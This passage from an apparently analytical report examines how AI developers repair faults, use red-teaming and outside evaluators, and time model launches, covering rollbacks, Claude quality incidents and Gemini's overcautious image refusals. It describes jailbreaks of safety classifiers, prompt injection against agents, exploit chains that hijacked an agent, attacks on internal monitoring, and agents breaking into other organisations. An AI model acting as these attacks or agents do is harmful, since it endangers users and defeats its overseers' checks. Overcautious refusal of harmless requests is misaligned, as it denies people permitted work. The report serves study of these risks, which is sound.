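| A fault a tenth as common that lasts 100 days | 200 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 million |

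On these assumptions, rollback prevented 5.2 million harmful answers by shortening only the part of the last term that follows detection. OpenAI took three of the four days to notice the fault and decide to act, so even an instant rollback would have left 600,000 harmful answers. Better tests before release reduce the failure rate, and a staged rollout reduces the number of users.

The bottom row roughly describes the period after the rollback, if the March version was a tenth as bad as the April update and stayed in general use until August. In that case it produced two and a half times as many harmful answers as the April update, but nobody would have raised an alarm on any single weekend. The estimate also counts all harmful answers equally, though most would have caused no more than annoyance.

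### Claude's quality problems

Detection can take much longer than a weekend. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describe two periods, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, when Claude models gave worse answers than usual. None of the faults was dangerous in itself, but Anthropic dated each one, which makes them useful evidence of how long detection can take.

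| Fault | Began | Anthropic's repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious coding errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| The model sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 17 |
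| Claude Code, a programming tool, reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write briefly made Claude Code's programming worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The misdirected requests show why a small fault is hard to see. At first they were 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, and users' complaints looked like the usual ones. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic divided work between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules, which most users would presumably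 want to keep, also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The repair also did not reach everyone at once. Anthropic deployed it on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out to its own service until 16 September and to Amazon's cloud until 18 September. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported no ongoing issues on 12 September, before either rollout was complete.

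A repair caused the dropped words. In December 2024 engineers had noticed a similar fault and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in other software. Central hosting spread this mistake to users as efficiently as it would have spread a correction.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems customers use, but quality declined again half a year later. The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models, while the 2026 faults came from changes to Claude Code and related products. Business customers who connected to the models directly saw no decline, so the 2025 improvements may have worked where Anthropic applied them. But the general pattern returned, as three separate changes produced a confusing decline, the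 company's tests initially missed it, and users supplied the evidence that led engineers to the causes. The lost reasoning had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic then promised to run more tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually.

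Outages get fixed much faster. On 16 June 2026, about one request in ten to several Claude models began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that the company posted a notice within six minutes and ended the problem in about two hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records another outage in September, which the company announced in seven minutes and ended in 80. A failed request triggers an automatic alarm, while a slightly worse answer looks like any other answer. Anthropic had the same power to change its servers in both cases, but it fixed the outages in hours and the worse answers in weeks. This supports the intermediate view that the industry handles visible errors well and hidden ones badly.

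### Google's suspension of images of people

Google's response to a scandal in 2024 was closer to grounding an aircraft. Early that February it added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, some of the generator's pictures had gone viral because they inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical settings. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February, Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported, and explained itself the next day.

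Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, named two causes of Gemini's image errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had adjusted the program to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The program had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Both were side effects of attempts to avoid older faults, such as violent or sexual pictures of real people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff a better launch process, stronger tests and more red-teaming, according to Michigan Public (2024).

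The feature stayed off for about six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates its return to 28 August. Google had a newer image model by then, and Quartz reported that Google would first offer the feature to paying customers who used English. This is good evidence for the optimists, because Google responded to an embarrassing fault by keeping the feature off for months and restoring it in stages, despite being in a crowded market. But Google gave up only one feature of one product, a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a new flagship model.

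The historical errors do not seem to have returned on a similar scale, but there is slight evidence that the excessive caution did. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained that from July 2026 another Google image tool had refused requests for images such as a farmer in a wheat field. One complaint about a different product cannot show that Google failed to learn.

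### Where a repair comes too late or cannot reach

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the original and publish a corrected version. But it cannot find out who has copies, whereas aviation regulators know where the airliners are. It also cannot make people switch to the corrected version, and users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards. The number of days in the exposure estimate has no upper limit for copies that remain in use.

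Downloading a model does protect users from forced updates like GPT-4o's, because nobody else can change a private copy. For ordinary quality faults, that protection may be worth losing the developer's fixes. It is a poor trade for a model that can help people make weapons, because a single unrepaired copy might be enough to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, withdrawing a hosted model would protect the public for only about that long.

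Even with a hosted model, a rollback changes only future answers. It cannot restore a deleted database, retrieve private data already copied, or undo a decision a user made on bad advice. An agent can do this kind of damage within minutes, long before a developer reads the first complaints. Rollback also does not help with failures before release, such as the agent break-ins of 2026, because no customer has the product yet.

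### Whether easy repair leads to less testing

Perrow's truck drivers drove faster once they had better brakes, and developers with an easy rollback might likewise test less. Suppose an untested update has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and a week of testing lowers this to 20 per cent but costs the company $10 million. A bad update costs the company $10 million a day until it is repaired. If repair takes 30 days, testing saves an expected $30 million and is worth doing. If repair takes four days, testing saves an expected $4 million, which is less than it costs, so the company will skip it.

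Users may still be better off. With slow repair and testing, they face a 20 per cent chance of 30 days of bad behaviour, or an average of six days per update. With fast repair and no testing, they face a 30 per cent chance of four days, or an average of 1.2 days. But this comparison holds only for harm that builds up day by day. If the damage is irreversible and happens on the first day, fast repair doesn't help, and skipping the tests has raised the chance of damage from 20 to 30 per cent. Easy rollback therefore makes it reasonable to test less for annoying faults, but doing the same for irreversible ones is dangerous. A company that uses the same release process for both may not notice the difference.

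There is little direct evidence that developers have given in to this temptation. OpenAI did not cite easy rollback as a reason for overruling its testers, though it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it properly. After their failures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised more testing, which is the opposite of what the truck drivers did. Outsiders can't easily check how much of that testing the companies carried out.

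Developers can reasonably answer calls for longer tests by saying that real use reveals faults no laboratory test would. For example, the fault that made Claude Code lose its reasoning appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, and an unrelated change hid it from most of the staff who might have seen it. Anthropic might still have missed it after several more weeks of testing.

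The reply does not excuse the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's own testers had already sensed the problem, and releasing the update to everyone mostly confirmed what they had said. A developer can also learn from real use without releasing to everyone. A release to one per cent of 200 million daily users would still reach two million people, who would encounter a one-in-10,000 fault about 200 times a day. The developer would still have to recognise those 200 answers as faulty, and users in OpenAI's A/B test had given the flattering answers good ratings.

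## Whether public red-teaming and government tests change releases

Developers can also ask outsiders to look for faults before release. Hobbyists attack models for prizes, government specialists probe unreleased safeguards, and a non-profit organisation has spent months inside Anthropic. Each group finds weaknesses, and the developer then decides whether to repair one, redesign a safeguard, give the model to fewer people, postpone the launch or cancel it. A repair may take a day's work, while a cancellation may cost a year's revenue, so the more expensive responses are the best evidence of how much outside testing matters.

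### Competitions and bounties

The best-known early exercise took place at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. More than 2,200 people attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in 50-minute turns, without knowing whose model they had been given. The organisers published their full analysis the following year, after developers had replaced some of the models. The event taught many people how language models fail, but it came too late to affect the release of the models they attacked.

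By 2025 red-teamers were targeting agents. That spring the security company Gray Swan ran a competition with UK AISI in which contestants attacked 22 models in 44 realistic settings. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by leaking private data. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. No model withstood them all, and larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

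A success rate of about 3.3 per cent per attempt can make an agent look much safer than it is against a patient attacker, who can keep trying. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time in 20 attempts and about 97 per cent of the time in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since some targets are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures.

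Developers also pay for attacks directly. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by *constitutional classifiers*, filters trained to recognise dangerous questions and answers. According to the unofficial site Learn Anthropic, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 interactions, and the filters held for five days. Four participants then passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

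OpenAI offered $25,000 that July for a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools. Testing began after the launch, and participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution when publication could give people a working method of extracting biological weapons advice, but it also stops other developers from learning of the weakness. Perrow's third condition requires companies to share what they learn.

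### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Newer safeguards are probably harder to defeat for the most dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a successor to the filters used in the public challenge. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack extracted answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The new system refused only 0.05 per cent of requests in ordinary use and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline filter. A developer under production pressure has less reason to weaken a filter that needs little computing power.

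Anthropic had reported a similar result before. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the original classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but a member of the public then found one in a later version during a challenge that lasted about a week. The two versions differed, partly because Anthropic had made the later one less likely to refuse harmless requests. Even so, 1,700 hours without a complete success is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

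Good test results also do not guarantee that a safeguard will work in daily use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Red-teamers who concentrate on defeating a filter may well miss such a gap.

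Agents are a harder problem because they read text written by strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem that developers will probably never fully solve. In a later Gray Swan competition for these attacks, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest and highest rates. At 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The two competitions used different scenarios, so their results do not show a trend, and both tested models that developers had replaced by autumn 2026.

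### The government tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of government testing on 12 September 2025, each describing its work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how it was built, then attacked the product after its release. CAISI's team found two security holes that appeared useless on their own. When the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, it could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day of hearing about them.

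OpenAI writes that CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities could not be exploited, but CyberScoop attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, the government team corrected a mistake by the company's own engineers, which is a stronger argument for outside testing than finding two more bugs.

The second project began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected defences so that testers could examine the others separately. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

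UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing software, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger.

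Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the constitutional classifiers, including tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received documentation of the safeguards, models with different levels of protection, and the classifiers' scores for each message. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic.

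The testers found attacks that got past the filters by disguising harmful text or making false statements. One universal jailbreak exposed a flaw so general that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking that particular attack. The testers also built a program that automatically improved weak attacks. It produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

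A private test of ChatGPT agent gave a more mixed result. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat. But it criticised OpenAI for relying heavily on monitoring the agent while it worked, since an attacker who defeated the monitoring might get past every safeguard. VentureBeat also reports that OpenAI reworked entire parts of the agent's architecture in response to its red-teamers' results.

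| Tester and target | Access and time | Main findings | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT agent | Early access, then attacks on the released product in July 2025 | Two holes that together allowed an attacker to impersonate users | Repair within one business day, after release |
| UK AISI, biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Prototypes, less restricted models and monitors' reasoning, from May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks | Repairs and retraining before and after the July launch |
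| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Prototypes, unprotected models and classifier scores, over about a year | Several universal jailbreaks and ways of disguising text | Repairs and one redesign, without published repair times |
| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities and heavy dependence on one kind of monitoring | Changes to entire parts of the agent's architecture, in response to red-teaming as a whole |

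The companies wrote the accounts behind the first three rows and chose which findings to describe, but the government bodies endorsed those accounts. UK AISI welcomed the two posts and referred readers to them. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements".

OpenAI does not list which of UK AISI's reports were still unresolved when ChatGPT agent went on sale. It may have resolved every serious one by then, much as passengers would hope an airline does with known faults. Or it may have launched with several unresolved, relying on its other defences and on fixing the rest later. Everything OpenAI has published is consistent with either possibility. A list of the unresolved reports would show how it weighs a known weakness against a launch date.

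### Agreements without a veto

All of this testing is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can forbid a developer to release a model, and a developer can withhold access to any model it does not want tested.

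Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security holes. Six days later, UK AISI published its evaluation, which found that the model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it at all. The result supported Anthropic's caution, but Anthropic had already announced the restriction. UK AISI may have influenced the decision privately, but nothing in the published record suggests that it made the decision, and it had no authority to do so.

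### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR, the organisation that estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, has tested frontier models since 2023. Its list of publications shows how closely it now works with developers. It published the summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day the model came out. Prospective buyers could read the summary, but it came too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay.

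METR also reviews Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this argument. The review was published on 8 May, three months after the model's release. That was too late to affect the release, but METR expected Anthropic to change its public report in response.

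In the deepest investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether using AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's description in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

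In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. It based this partly on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the possible ones had changed several times during the investigation.

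Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could say that its conclusions depended on parts Anthropic had redacted, but not what those parts contained.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair, since METR was worried about that kind of acceleration. But outsiders cannot tell which cuts Anthropic made for safety and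 which for its business.

METR had not faced this problem earlier in the year, when it studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since an account of how agents might misbehave reveals less about how to build a better model than an account of what speeds up research.

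Even the redacted report provided some check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal evidence, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could not have discovered this from published documents.

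METR's warning probably did not affect a release. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, four days after METR published. The warning was about the speed of research, not those models in particular, so the launches do not show that Anthropic ignored a finding against them. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote publicly that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood, and Anthropic kept the authority to decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

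### Evaluators with employee-like access

METR's investigation was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators whom Amodei promised in September and Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

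The publication terms are better than those for the November report. Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. But if those categories turn out to include anything that might help a competitor train a model, the team could face the same cuts as its colleagues.

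Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators.

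Under Anthropic's standard of independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR comes close to meeting this standard. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to models. This addresses part of Dave Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen, which depended on its clients' fees, but not his worry that evaluators will want to work for the companies they examine.

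Faculty, another of Anthropic's planned evaluators, fits the standard less well because it belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so Faculty has a good deal to lose from a hostile report. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so it could replace a strict one at renewal without vetoing any findings.

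### The comparison with aircraft certification

A manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner to US airlines until the FAA has certified the design. AI testing differs from this process, and some of the differences matter much more than others.

| | Aircraft certification | CAISI and UK AISI tests | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The FAA, in published rules | Largely the developer, in its policies and safety framework | METR chooses its own questions, and Anthropic sets the thresholds for action |
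| Who pays | The manufacturer for most tests, taxpayers for the FAA | Taxpayers for the testers, the developer for access and staff time | Donors for METR, Anthropic for access and office space |
| Who can refuse a release | The FAA | The developer | The developer |

Who pays for testing is perhaps the least important difference between aircraft certification and METR's evaluations. Aircraft manufacturers pay for most of the testing and, as with the 737 MAX, do some of the certification work themselves, so METR's funding looks more independent. But Anthropic can launch a model without METR's approval, whereas Boeing needed approval from the FAA.

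The lack of an agreed standard is a bigger problem. An airliner's wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and the manufacturer doesn't choose that number. Language models have no equivalent threshold. If red-teamers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, no published rule sets whether that is enough. OpenAI notes that UK AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". That was sensible for a voluntary project, but a regulator could hardly let each company define the standard it must meet.

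An aircraft design also changes slowly, and the manufacturer needs approval for major modifications. But an AI developer may alter a model's instructions, filters and tools many times after the last outside test. OpenAI therefore argues that continuing collaboration can be more useful than a single evaluation before launch. CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent supports this argument, because its team found the vulnerabilities in the released product.

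A law could give the testers more power, and the two proposals associated with Anthropic would do this in very different ways. Amodei's November outline would work somewhat like certification. A government agency would set thresholds and could block a model that crossed them without adequate safeguards. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model. It would have to prove to a federal judge in Washington that the model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must prove that its aircraft is safe.

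### Whether the tests decide anything

The record so far suggests that voluntary tests improve safeguards but do not determine whether or when models are released. Developers acted on many findings, sometimes within a day and sometimes by redesigning part of a system. But no developer publicly canceled or postponed a launch because of what outsiders found in the tests described here. METR published its most critical reviews after the models were on sale, and the government bodies could only advise.

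An optimist can fairly object that this is the wrong test. If UK AISI finds a weakness in June and OpenAI repairs it before a launch in July, the public gets a safer product with no delay to observe. Aircraft certification mostly works this way too, since manufacturers would rather correct a design than have the FAA reject it. On this view, frequent repairs and few rejections are signs of good testing.

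The objection is convincing for weaknesses that developers can fix in the time available, but it has little bearing on those they can't. Prompt injection may be one of these. OpenAI continued to offer a browser with a built-in agent while acknowledging that it would probably never fully solve the problem. That may have been reasonable, since people also use email despite fraud, but the decision was OpenAI's, and outside testers had no way to require a higher standard.

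The best counter-example comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the company's caution, reports that Anthropic was holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improved. CAISI and UK AISI had contributed a lot to testing those classifiers, so their work may well have affected the decision, but Anthropic has not published which findings led to it. Anthropic also decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough.

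Testing tied to a launch can also come too late, because developers use their models internally first. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and in 2026 agents broke into other organisations while developers were still testing them. METR has since tested the systems meant to catch such agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and in the autumn another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the companies had not known about.

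## Whether safety concerns move launch dates

Outside testers are not publicly known to have delayed a launch, but developers have held back several models on their own judgement. The optimists' last prediction was that a company would delay a launch if its tests went badly, even when a competitor was about to release a model. This is hard to check because nearly everyone who knows the original schedule works for the company. Unnamed employees may have seen only part of the work, and executives have reasons to present a commercial delay as a safety measure. Sworn testimony, legal filings and embarrassing admissions are better evidence, but they are rarer.

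### Microsoft's test in India

The best-documented case of a skipped check, and one of the smallest, is a test Microsoft ran in India in late 2022. Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. It did not wait for approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review such models first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using an OpenAI model, then admitted that it had used one and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted the companies to get used to following the procedure before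 the models became more powerful.

According to evidence at the trial, OpenAI also nearly skipped a check on a new model. Mira Murati, formerly the company's chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think the model needed to go to the board. She said that what Altman told her was untrue. Murati left OpenAI and founded a competitor, so she is not a neutral witness, but lying under oath would have put her at legal risk.

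### Bard, GPT-4o and o3

Google launched Bard in March 2023, about six weeks after the telescope error that sharply reduced Alphabet's market value. The following month Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that one tester had called the chatbot a "pathological liar" and another had warned that its scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews of AI products for possible harm, overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard despite reviewers' objections.

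OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post, citing unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One insider, a member of the team responsible for the tests, considered them rushed but sufficient. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts are fairly good evidence of production pressure, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI released a model it should have held back.

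Matthew and Maria Raine made a more serious claim when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, killed himself. They allege that Altman brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to red-team the model. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. The claim about shortened tests closely resembles the Post's report from a year earlier, so it does not independently confirm that report. Internal emails or testimony about who asked for more time, and what Altman answered, would be much stronger evidence.

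In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its most powerful models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its increased use of automated tests.

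Automation is a reasonable answer for tests made up of thousands of set questions, because a computer can run them overnight. It helps less with tests in which people have to invent new attacks and learn from their failures. METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. Because METR is a named source, its statement is better evidence than the accounts of the Financial Times' unnamed sources, though it describes a less extreme case.

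### Late safety documents

A system card published on launch day lets buyers and critics see which tests the developer ran. In 2024 and 2025, several came late.

| Product | Launch | System card or equivalent | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep research, an OpenAI research agent | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
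| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

The companies had explanations. Google described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and said it had tested the model before release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. A late card does not prove that a developer skipped a test, because it may have tested the model properly and been slow to write up the results. But the public had been using Grok 4 for six weeks by the time xAI published its card, so anyone who found a gap in the tests could no longer argue for delaying the launch.

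Anthropic published a long system card when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But the launch broke a 2023 commitment to define its next safety level first, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that it had since replaced that version of its policy.

A developer that publishes a card late may now be breaking the law. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety report no later than the launch of a new frontier model. If cards now arrive on time, SB 53 is part of the reason.

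### Hurry in 2026

Anthropic supplied some of the clearest evidence of a hurried launch in 2026. It wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff, working "under time pressure", used the model to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It also acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics expect this sort of pressure, but an error-inducing company would be unlikely to disclose it voluntarily.

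The launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September attracted more criticism, because Amodei had called for slower progress only ten days earlier. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* describes the model as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reports Anthropic's explanation that Amodei's call mainly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. That position is coherent, but it meant the call did not restrict anything Anthropic was ready to sell. The timing alone does not show that Anthropic cut any tests short, and METR had evaluated the model before its release.

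### Mythos, Astra and Argon

Anthropic has held back a finished model for longer than it took to test most of the models above. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June. He estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though his word is the only evidence for the size of that loss. The restriction was easy to verify, since the public could not buy the model and selected organisations could use it to find and fix security flaws in their software.

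Safety may not have been the only reason Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Fortune reported in March 2026 that a leaked draft of the company's announcement described the model as expensive to run. A company that cannot yet serve a model to millions of people loses less by restricting it. The restriction was also imperfect, because an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

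Anthropic ended the hold in June, and the White House then shut the release down, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's year. Seven days into the halt, thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that it had slightly less than an even chance of ending by 1 July. The halt is the most forceful outside intervention in a frontier launch so far. CAISI's testers can't veto releases, but other parts of the government evidently had enough leverage over Anthropic to stop one. The halt is hard to count as evidence that the company avoids errors, since Anthropic had decided that the model was ready.

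OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. Outsiders can check this restriction by asking the model for help with an attack. OpenAI gave up some sales to security specialists and, for a while, some attention from hobbyists. It kept most of the revenue from a new flagship, because people who want help with spreadsheets or programming do not need those capabilities.

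OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training in August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed number of weeks. Outsiders can judge whether a delay was long enough only if they know the standard, and companies have announced the lengths of their delays more readily than the conditions for ending them.

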